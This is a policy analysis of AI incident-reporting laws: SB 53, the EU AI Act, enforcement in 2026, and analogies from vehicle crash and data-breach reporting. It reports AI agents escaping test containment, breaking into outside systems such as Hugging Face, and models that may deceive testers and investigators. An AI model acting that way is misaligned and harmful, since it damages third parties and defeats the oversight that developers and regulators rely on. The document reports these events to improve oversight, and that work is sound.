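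Developers probably already have the records needed to find unreported incidents. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's incident response plan covers a wider range of safety incidents than the law does, and staff analyse each one to decide whether OpenAI must report it. OpenAI should therefore have an internal list that includes more incidents than it must report, with a decision for each. A law could require developers to keep such a list, record the reason for every decision not to report, and show it to an auditor.

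The list would omit incidents that the company itself had missed, so an auditor would have to search the raw records to find them. Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs found six break-ins. An auditor who read a random fraction f of those runs would miss all six with a probability of roughly (1 − f)^6. To bring that probability below 5%, the auditor would have to read at least 39% of the runs, or about 55,000. The July hack would have been far easier to find. If 700 of 50,000 agents took part, a random sample of about 210 transcripts would have a 95% chance of including at least one from those 700.

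Random sampling can therefore uncover widespread misconduct, but it's a poor way to find rare events. For those, an auditor could start from network logs and read only the runs that sent traffic outside the test environment, or have an AI model read every transcript, as METR did in its inquiry.

The EU has begun to create this kind of access. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page describes rules, in force since 10 August 2026, on how providers must give the Commission access to their models, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how it runs proceedings that may end in a fine. Access to a model is less useful here than access to logs, because testing a model today won't show what copies of it did in May. But the Commission can also demand documents, so the EU duty partly passes the test of checkable compliance. SB 53 currently fails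 it because it requires no outside auditor, and without a leak or a victim California would have had little reason to suspect a missing report.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which contains the reporting duty. The Office also launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other companies' models.

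In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests cover security, external evaluation, and how providers monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions are about whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Incident reporting isn't one of the topics she named, although the questions on Article 55 may have covered it.

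In public the Commission had already taken a firm tone a month earlier. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier, who told reporters on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The first EU case over the summer's incidents may therefore turn on how the companies ran their tests, and a failure to report may not feature in it. (Stanciuc dates the requests to October, so the two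 companies may have received a second round.)

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of the Hugging Face hack in August. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announces a subpoena to OpenAI and adds that the office is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

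The complaint accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports an allegation that the agents escaped containment more than 80 times. Many of those escapes may belong to the same July episode, and on OES's reading few, if any, would have required a report. Still, the public had heard of only a handful. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigators.

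Neither the Commission nor California has announced a fine for failing to report an incident, or said how many reports it has received. The first figures may come from OES, whose yearly report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The closest older duty is a June 2021 order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It requires more than a hundred manufacturers and operators to report crashes of cars that drive themselves or help the driver to steer. The order names the companies, so it is clear who is covered. It applies if the automated system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company doesn't have to decide whether the system was at fault.

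Under the original terms, a company had one day to report a serious crash, such as one that killed someone, put someone in hospital or set off an airbag, and had to update the report after ten days. Operators of driverless cars reported minor crashes monthly. A company with nothing new to report in a month had to file a form confirming that.

In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes, and they must report minor crashes only if the property damage exceeds $1,000. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because the car was towed. The changes reduced paperwork but kept the 30-second rule, which makes the reporting trigger clear.

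NHTSA's case against Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, shows how the agency treats an incomplete report. In October 2023 another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In a separate settlement, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it filed a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing its California permit for driverless cars three weeks after the crash probably cost it far more.

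Cruise filed its report on time, and its offence was leaving information out. It had little chance of hiding what happened, because firefighters freed the woman from under the car and the car's cameras filmed the incident. If an AI agent breaks into a database, there may be no witnesses, and the developer may have the only recording.

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla, which had reported some crashes months after they happened. NHTSA could see the delay because each report gives the date of the crash. An AI authority would need equivalent dates to detect late reports.

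Incident counts are hard to compare across companies. In roughly the first ten months of NHTSA's crash reporting order, manufacturers reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. NHTSA warned against ranking companies by these counts, partly because some makers' cars send crash data automatically, while other makers may learn of a crash only when a customer complains. An AI developer with good monitoring would likewise look worse than a careless one.

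### How much older duties miss, and whether they help

Under-reporting can be severe. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that hospitals reported less than 1% of their problems with medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA was less likely to hear about more serious problems. Manufacturers already had to report, but hospitals, which saw the problems first, did not, and this partly explains the low figure. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990. Outside testers of AI models are in much the same position as hospitals were before 1990.

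Enforcement can also be slow even when an incident injures someone. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board announces ‘first-ever enforcement action’ on reporting rule* describes the first case resolved under a 2020 rule on reporting accidental chemical releases. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, agreed to pay $45,273 for failing to report an injury from June 2023, an amount that would hardly deter a company of that size.

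The best evidence that disclosure reduces harm comes from laws that require companies to tell people when a breach has exposed their data. American states adopted these laws in different years, so researchers could compare states that had one with states that did not yet have one. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version, with data up to 2006, estimated a reduction of just under 2%.

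The effect is modest, and it may not carry over to AI. Breach laws probably work because customers who receive a notice can protect themselves, and because companies improve their security to avoid the embarrassment of sending one. A confidential report to OES does neither directly, and can help only if officials act on it or pass on a warning. SB 53's reporting provisions don't require a developer to tell the victim of an incident. Adding that requirement would bring the law closer to breach laws, for which there is evidence of an effect.

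### Reasons to keep quiet

OpenAI's experience after it publicly disclosed the July hack would worry any company deciding whether to report an incident. The table counts the days from that disclosure, on 21 July.

| Date in 2026 | Step taken | Days after disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 August | State attorneys general write to OpenAI demanding information | 14 |
| 21 August | Alabama announces a subpoena | 31 |
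| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests to model providers | 34 |
| 29 September | California serves a subpoena | 70 |
| 30 September | The press reports a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into several developers | 71 |
| 16 November | California sues | 118 |

According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, the attorneys general wrote that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight". Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that regulators' inquiries into the big AI companies are increasing generally.

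These actions respond to the hack itself, and OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent once Hugging Face had announced the breach. A company whose victim hasn't noticed anything could stay silent. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost the company L in lawsuits and lost business, and that hiding it would cost L plus a fine F if somebody found out. Reporting then makes financial sense only if the chance of discovery is greater than L / (L + F).

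Suppose, for illustration, that L is $20 million, whether the company reports the incident or is found out. Under SB 53, where the maximum fine is $1 million, reporting costs less than staying silent only if the chance of discovery is above 95%. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million, and the threshold falls to about 6%. A safe harbour could lower the threshold by reducing the cost of reporting. If it cut that cost to $5 million but left the cost of exposure unchanged, the SB 53 threshold would fall to about 24% with no increase in the fine.

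Real companies don't decide only this way. Concealment can lead to criminal charges, as it did for Cruise, and engineers may refuse to take part in it. But California's fine is so small beside the likely cost of a lawsuit that it can't do much by itself to deter concealment, and regulators rarely impose the maximum. A drafter there therefore has to raise the chance of discovery, raise the penalty for hiding an incident, or lower the cost of reporting.

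### Safe harbours and accountability

The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear that sharing will lead to penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It also wants lawmakers to ensure that joining a voluntary sharing scheme doesn't trigger a duty to report. The Forum's members would benefit from such protections, but its March 2025 agreement is a useful model. Under it, members share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, and recipients may use the information only for listed safety purposes.

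A law could restrict the use of incident reports in a similar way. Aviation rules give pilots immunity from most sanctions for inadvertent mistakes, but that would go too far for a company whose AI agents have damaged someone else's business. A narrower rule would bar plaintiffs and prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence of fault, but let them prove the same facts from logs, witnesses and subpoenaed documents. The company could then report candidly without fearing that its account would be used as evidence against it. Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI, and Bonta could still bring his case.

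The safe harbour should depend on the report being prompt and honest. A developer that knew about an incident and filed three months late, or left out the worst part as Cruise did, would lose it and face the highest fines. Companies would then gain most by reporting early, when a warning is also most useful.

Confidentiality, unlike immunity, stops outsiders from noticing that a report is missing. SB 53's exemption from public records requests also covers reports from covered employees, according to the California Legislature, and OES must allow only staff who need to know to see reports about internal use. There are good reasons to protect details that would help an attacker or reveal trade secrets, but they don't apply to the fact that a company filed a report. OES could publish each developer's name and the number of reports it filed that year. A journalist or engineer who knew of three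 incidents would then see a problem if the published number was one. The drawback is the unfair ranking that NHTSA warned about, but an authority could reduce this problem by also publishing how each company looks for incidents.

### What OpenAI's voluntary framework adds

OpenAI's September 2026 framework for reporting misalignment goes further than the state laws in one respect, because it covers behaviour that has harmed nobody. California law would probably not have required any of the six accounts OpenAI released with the framework, unless the behaviour involved serious deception of the company. The accounts are public, so other developers can look for the same behaviour in their own models.

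The framework adds little as a check on unreported incidents. OpenAI decides what counts as misalignment, what to publish and when. It confirmed the wiki incident only after outside researchers published their findings. An engineer who believes the company is breaking its own policy can complain internally, but has no clear legal protection for telling the state.

SB 53 offers a way to enforce OpenAI's September commitment to disclose misalignment publicly. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that failing to comply with it violates the law. OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose. In the section on external reporting, OpenAI promises to analyse whether the law requires a report or a voluntary commitment makes one advisable, and to report to the authorities on time if an incident is reportable.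 That section does not commit OpenAI to disclosing misalignment publicly. If OpenAI moved its September commitment into the framework, breaking that commitment could bring a fine, and any employee could report the breach with legal protection. OpenAI could still rewrite the framework later, but it would have to publish a justification for any material change.

### What reporting costs

Nobody has published an estimate of what AI incident reporting would cost, so the nearest guide is CISA's estimate for its pending rule on cyber incidents. In 2024, CISA expected about 210,000 reports over 11 years, costing industry $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion. That is roughly $6,700 per report for companies and $5,700 for the government.

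At those rates, six AI incidents a year would cost the developers about $40,000 in total and the authority about $34,000. If there were 1,800 near misses a year, the highest estimate, they would cost the developers about $12 million and the authority about $10 million. The companies could easily pay either amount, but $10 million a year is a lot for a state office.

The averages may overstate some costs of an AI rule and understate others. Much of the cyber rule's cost to industry comes from hundreds of thousands of organisations working out whether it applies to them, whereas only a few AI developers would each need to do this once. But an AI incident can take far more work to understand than a typical cyberattack. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in its inquiry into part of the July hack. An authority that paid for two such inquiries a year would spend about $800,000 on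 computing alone, more than twenty times what it would spend on six reports at CISA's average. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report doesn't create the capacity to respond, and on these figures a legislature should budget mainly for investigators.

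## Whether the duty keeps working as models change

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 computing operations in training. SB 53 requires reports only about models above that threshold. Anthropic would therefore have had no duty under the act to tell the state about a disaster caused by one of the smaller models, regardless of the death toll.

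In 2025, California's legislature chose a threshold of 10^26 training operations to identify the most capable models. Kaplan's statement covers some models that advanced the frontier, so within about a year the threshold had become a poor guide to capability. Other parts of a reporting duty can go out of date in the same way, because each depends on an assumption about how models work.

### What the computing thresholds count

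Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, which is called pretraining, and then have it practise tasks such as writing code, often through reinforcement learning. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 53 adds up the computation used in initial training and in later fine-tuning or modifications. The act also counts reinforcement learning, according to AGORA's copy of the text.

Anthropic has clarified that its low figures include the later stages, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms, which get more out of the same computation.

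In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 fell below the threshold, while Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably exceeded it. If he is right, Opus 4.7, which reached a company's live database during Anthropic's tests, was not a frontier model under California law, and OES could not have required a report about it even if someone had been hurt.

How quickly a threshold becomes outdated depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^26 / g^t operations after t years. That number falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 once g^t exceeds 10, which takes about two years if g is 3 and a little over three if g is 2.

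California's threshold also applies model by model. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, one model above the threshold, but it must report only incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". SB 53 encourages reports about its smaller models but does not require them. The act's protections for employees are wider because their definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model of any size. An Anthropic safety engineer could therefore have legal protection for warning the Attorney General about a danger from a smaller Claude model, even though Anthropic would have no duty to report an incident involving that model.

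The EU's threshold is lower than California's, and the AI Act's recitals include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53 doesn't mention. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above the threshold, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk. California has no power to make either kind of exception.

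The two laws also differ when one company modifies another's model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the second company becomes a provider itself only if its changes use more than a third of the original training computation. The table shows four invented cases.

| Case | California SB 53 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations | No duty to report | Presumed systemic risk |
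| One company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25, and another adds 2 × 10^25 of fine-tuning | The result is a frontier model, but apparently neither company is its frontier developer | The first company remains responsible for its model |
| A developer trains a small model with 8 × 10^24, using text that took another 4 × 10^24 to generate | No duty to report | Presumed systemic risk |
| A developer starts from a model trained with 7 × 10^25 and upgrades it four times, using 10^25 each time | Duty begins with the fourth upgrade | Presumed systemic risk from the start |

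In the second case, two of SB 53's definitions don't match. Computation from the original training run counts toward whether the modified model is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations itself, and each of these companies stayed below that. A drafter could fix this by defining the company that takes a model over the threshold as its developer.

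### Other ways to decide who is covered

One alternative to counting computation is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on this loss, and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss would suit a reporting law badly because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they hack.

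Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that computing thresholds can't account for agents at all. In a memo on New York's law, which they summarise in the paper, they recommend considering how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and what tools it controls. These features greatly affect how dangerous a system is. An older model with access to a bank's payment system could do more damage than a newer one that only answers questions.

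Tools and autonomy are harder to write into a definition than training computation. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, which reviews the act's scope each year, to consider whether a company can work out before training that the law will cover it, how complicated that is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Training computation does well on the first two criteria, because a developer plans it in advance and only has to add it up, but badly on the third. A definition based on tools and autonomy would fail the first, because nobody can know before training what tools customers will connect to a model.

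A simpler fix would keep the threshold for deciding which companies are covered, but make each of them report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models. The legislature has already drafted most of the wording, since the employee protections repeat the definition of a critical safety incident with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". The change would add few reports, because most of the definition still requires someone to be hurt. It would miss a new company that trained a dangerous model very efficiently and had never crossed the threshold.

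### Why harm is the most durable trigger

Defining an incident by the harm it causes works for any kind of model but produces late reports. Defining it by the model's behaviour can produce earlier reports, but the drafter has to describe that behaviour and will probably do so in terms of the models available at the time.

SB 53's deception clause doesn't apply in an evaluation designed to elicit deception. This exception makes sense if an evaluation is a separate event that a researcher sets up and later reviews. But a developer could have one model invent deception tests for another and run them all day, then argue that the exception covers almost everything the second model does inside the company.

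It can also be unclear whether a model is in a test, as when Anthropic's supposedly simulated exercises ran on the real internet. A rule based on the boundaries of the test environment would avoid both problems.

Another problem with the clause, which gets worse as models improve, is that a company can report deception only if it notices it. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning rewards models for misleading testers and incident investigators, and that researchers lack reliable ways to reduce this. If they are right, the clause would produce the fewest reports about the models that deceive best. OES then couldn't tell whether a low number of reports meant that models had become honest or had become harder to catch.

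### Groups of agents

SB 53 refers throughout to "a frontier model", as if each incident involved only one. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents running on two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Both models belonged to OpenAI, so it was clear which company should report. If agents from three developers had cooperated, each company would have held part of the record. Each would have had to report an incident that pertained to its own model, but might not have known that one had occurred.

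The harm threshold is also difficult to apply to groups of agents. A catastrophic risk involves more than $1 billion in damage from "a single incident". If 1,000 agents share a method on a message board and each steals $1.2 million from a different company, the thefts total $1.2 billion. Together they meet the threshold if they count as one incident, but each falls far short if they count separately. The legislature cut the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July 2025 draft, and a company could cite the cut to argue that the thefts are separate incidents. Drafters can avoid this argument by stating that events count as one incident if the agents shared a goal, a method or a means of communication.

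A law could also require a developer to report an incident when its systems or models were probably involved, and leave investigators to determine which agent did what. The Code of Practice comes close to this, since a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

### Misalignment or a security breach

Agents that break into computers concern both security staff and alignment researchers, which helps explain why Anthropic changed its mind about the cause of break-ins by its own agents. If a law required reports of "misalignment", whether a company had to report a break-in could depend on which of its teams investigated first.

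OpenAI has suggested wording that doesn't depend on why a model acted or whether its developer had released it. In August, the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information.

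Under this wording, the July hack and Anthropic's break-ins would probably qualify, while the wiki posts and visa forms wouldn't. The word "could" might also bring in some failed attempts. But the definition requires both a bypass and a threat to confidential information, so an agent that got into a hospital's computers and shut them down without reading anything might fall outside it. The events of 5 July would probably fall outside too, because the server that OpenAI's agents took over belonged to OpenAI. A drafter could replace the second condition with any unauthorised access to, or disruption of, an outside system.

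### Openly released models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and usually can't see what people then do with the models. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that openly available models could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop it by repairing the flaws it uses. The Toronto worm, according to a description that Matias and Zhang quote, "adapts its strategy as it spreads from one device to the next".

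Suppose criminals released a worm like this and it did $2 billion in damage. It would fit the substance of California's definition well, because the model would be carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. But OES might never receive a report. The criminals wouldn't file one, and SB 53 wouldn't require the victims to. The developer would have to report only if its model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only once it discovered that its model was involved. If most Claude models fall below that threshold, many open models probably do too.

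The EU's duty covers developers of open models that carry systemic risk, and the Code commits signatories to look for incidents. Searching helps if a victim or journalist can identify the model involved. A developer that hasn't signed could wait for others to report incidents to it.

Matias and Zhang want reporting to span the whole deployment supply chain, including companies that host models, build products on them or run them as agents. These companies have different information. A hosting site can track how often people download a model but not what they do with it, and a cloud provider may notice strange traffic. A business that runs an agent has the agent's logs, so it is the most useful source of reports on ordinary accidents, though the victim is usually the best source on an attack.

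Extending the duty this far would bring in many companies. By early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. Muse, an agent system that Meta released in September, passed four million users within weeks. A duty on everyone who runs an agent would cost far more than one on a few developers, and most of those people would never learn of it. Matias and Zhang suggest making reports easy to file, which helps, but a legislature would also have to limit the duty to severe harms or to companies above a certain size. They also point out that AI has no common standards for describing incidents, so reports from many kinds of company would be hard to compare.

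### Deadlines and report contents

A 72-hour deadline doesn't depend on assumptions about models, but the rule for when it starts does. SB 53 counts from when a developer discovers an incident, and its drafters presumably had a person in mind. Companies increasingly use software, including other AI models, to monitor their agents. If a monitoring model flags a break-in on Monday and no employee reads the alert until Friday, the act doesn't specify which day counts. Illinois's reasonable-belief test leaves the same doubt. A drafter could treat an alert as known to the company after a fixed time, such as two days, even if nobody has read it, so that companies with careless monitoring would gain less from leaving alerts unread.

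The required contents of a report become outdated faster. An investigator can list the inputs and outputs that the Code asks for when the incident is one conversation with a chatbot, but can hardly do so for 700 agents that ran for days and read one another's messages. Developers also update models so often that a model's name may not identify which version was running. An authority needs to be able to change the questions on its form when the answers no longer help.

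### How each law can change

California has a weak process for updating SB 53. The Department of Technology's first yearly recommendations on the act's scope are due by 1 January 2027. Kaplan's disclosure came four weeks before that deadline, so the department has a strong reason to propose a change. But it can only advise, and its review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, where most of the problems in 2026 arose. According to the California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but the legislature dropped that power.

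The second means is the power to accept a federal rule in place of California's. OES must revoke its approval if the federal rule stops meeting the act's conditions, and a developer can withdraw its choice to follow the federal rule. California could lose information this way, because the federal rule doesn't have to require any reports to the state. The power is also mostly meant to save companies from reporting twice. Developers choose whether to use it, so a tougher federal rule would reach only those that volunteered for it.

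New York's new office, too, can only recommend changes. California, New York and Illinois each wrote the shared definition into a statute, so correcting it takes three separate laws.

The EU can change some parts of its rules quickly. The Commission can issue new guidelines by itself, and it can amend the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or member states object. The AI Act also directs the AI Office to encourage reviews of the Code of Practice, although companies would have to accept the revised text. Changing the definition of a serious incident requires a full amendment to the Act. The AI Omnibus, which amended the Act, took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to its entry into force in July 2026. That was fast for EU legislation, and the approaching start of the high-risk rules had made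 it urgent.

### California's attempts at repair since July 2026

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on 21 July. On 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI's proposal followed on 21 August, in the last days of the legislative session. No such amendment seems to have passed, since the governor was still recommending wider incident reporting three months later.

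On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations and convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The order also sped up two laws he had recently signed. SB 813 provides for independent organisations that check AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. These laws could supply the outside auditors that SB 53 lacks, but they don't change which incidents a developer must report. In late October lawmakers questioned AI executives at a committee hearing (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026).

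The recommendations came out on 18 November, 120 days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposed state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing from training onwards, and powers to order a model's shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors. It also called for expanded incident reporting but did not name the events to add. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide what becomes of the proposals.

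California state senators introduced a package of AI bills on 7 December, the first day of the new session. It includes safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The Assure Act is probably the bill closest to the reporting duty. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that it would extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. That could settle whether incidents during training would have to be reported.

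Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would make developers publish monthly reports on how they use their computing power (Focal News, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills*, 2026). OES could use these reports to check which models exceed a computing threshold, and could limit AI research at companies that were advancing dangerously fast. The bill targets the five fastest-moving companies, and OES would adjust its limits every quarter (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026). The legislature would set the aim and leave the numbers to OES, which is roughly the division that SB 53 lacks. Attorney General Rob Bonta supports the bill and presents it as a response to the problems behind his lawsuit against OpenAI.

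None of this will change the law soon. SB 53 took 265 days from introduction to the governor's signature. A bill introduced on 7 December that moved at the same speed would become law in late August 2027 and, under California's usual rule, take effect the following January, more than seventeen months after the hack. A two-thirds majority can make a bill effective at once, but that looks unlikely for proposals this ambitious. The legislature could pass a short amendment on incident reporting separately, and faster. OpenAI has asked for one, and Singer and colleagues list fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to secure.

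### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override SB 53. The law doesn't apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, but its provisions can survive separately, so a federal reporting duty might replace California's while leaving the employee protections in place. Congress was deadlocked on AI when OpenAI made its August proposal, but OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told the *Guardian* that he expected a national law with mandatory safety standards in early 2027.

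Even without action by Congress, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal agency and a developer. If a contract for military or intelligence work required secrecy about incidents, the developer might not have to report one to California. The legislature probably had little choice, since states can't easily interfere with federal contracts. But as the government uses frontier models for more of its work, the clause could keep more incidents from the state. A federal law that required developers to report the same incidents to a federal agency would solve this problem.

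### The right level for each part

The table places each part of a reporting duty at the level where lawmakers or officials could change it about as often as needed.

| Part of the duty | Level | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The obligation, who receives reports, and the penalties | Statute | These don't depend on how models work, and fines need a firm legal basis |
| Which models of a covered company count | Statute: all its general-purpose models | A company is easier to identify than a model and changes less |
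| The computing threshold, or a better measure | Regulation, reviewed yearly | Better algorithms keep lowering the computation that a capable model needs |
| Deaths, serious injuries, major damage and unauthorised access to outside systems | Statute | People can recognise these whatever the model |
| Named near misses, such as an escape from a sealed test | Regulation | The list should grow as incidents reveal new warning signs |
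| Deception and similar behaviour | Regulation, with examples in guidance | Researchers haven't settled the concepts, and tests keep changing |
| The length of the deadline | Statute | A number of hours doesn't age quickly |
| What counts as knowing of an incident | Statute for the test, guidance for examples | Reasonable belief is a stable idea, but monitoring methods change |
| Contents of the first notice | Statute | A few facts are enough for any kind of model |
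| Contents of the full report | Regulation or an official form | Investigators learn which questions help |
| Formats for logs and for identifying agents | Code or technical standard | Engineers have to agree on the details, which change with their software |
| Reports from companies that host or run open models | Guidance and voluntary reports, then statute | Nobody yet knows which of these companies see enough to report usefully |

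### The case against delegating too much

Agencies aren't always faster than legislatures. CISA has spent more than four years on its unfinished CIRCIA rule, while California passed SB 53 in under nine months. An agency has to consult, answer comments and sometimes defend its rule in court, and a small office such as the AI team at OES may have few people for this work. Each regulation in the table would need staff to write it, and without them the old text would stay in force.

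An agency that can widen the definition of a reportable incident can also narrow it, as NHTSA did when it relaxed its crash-reporting order. Few people would notice, whereas a legislature would have to vote on the change in public. Frontier developers have a strong interest in each change and lawyers to follow it, while the people an AI incident might harm don't know in advance who they are.

The agency would also draw its experts from a small pool. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, the study of how to implement SB 53, one has since joined OES, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. These moves aren't improper, and a regulator needs people who understand the models. But the officials who set a threshold may be former colleagues of people at the companies that have to meet it, which is a reason not to let either the agency or the companies set the main duties.

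Frequent changes also make a duty harder to obey. A company deserves to know in advance what it can be fined for, and a definition that changes every quarter may leave it checking a March incident against January's rules. Delegation could also make the state laws diverge. If three agencies each revised the shared definition, a developer might have to assess the same break-in three times.

A statute can reduce most of these risks by letting the agency add reportable events but not remove those the legislature named. Changes could take effect on one fixed date a year, with published reasons, and the three states could agree to consult one another first. The list in the statute should be short, because companies would have to keep reporting any event on it that turned out to be trivial until the legislature removed it.
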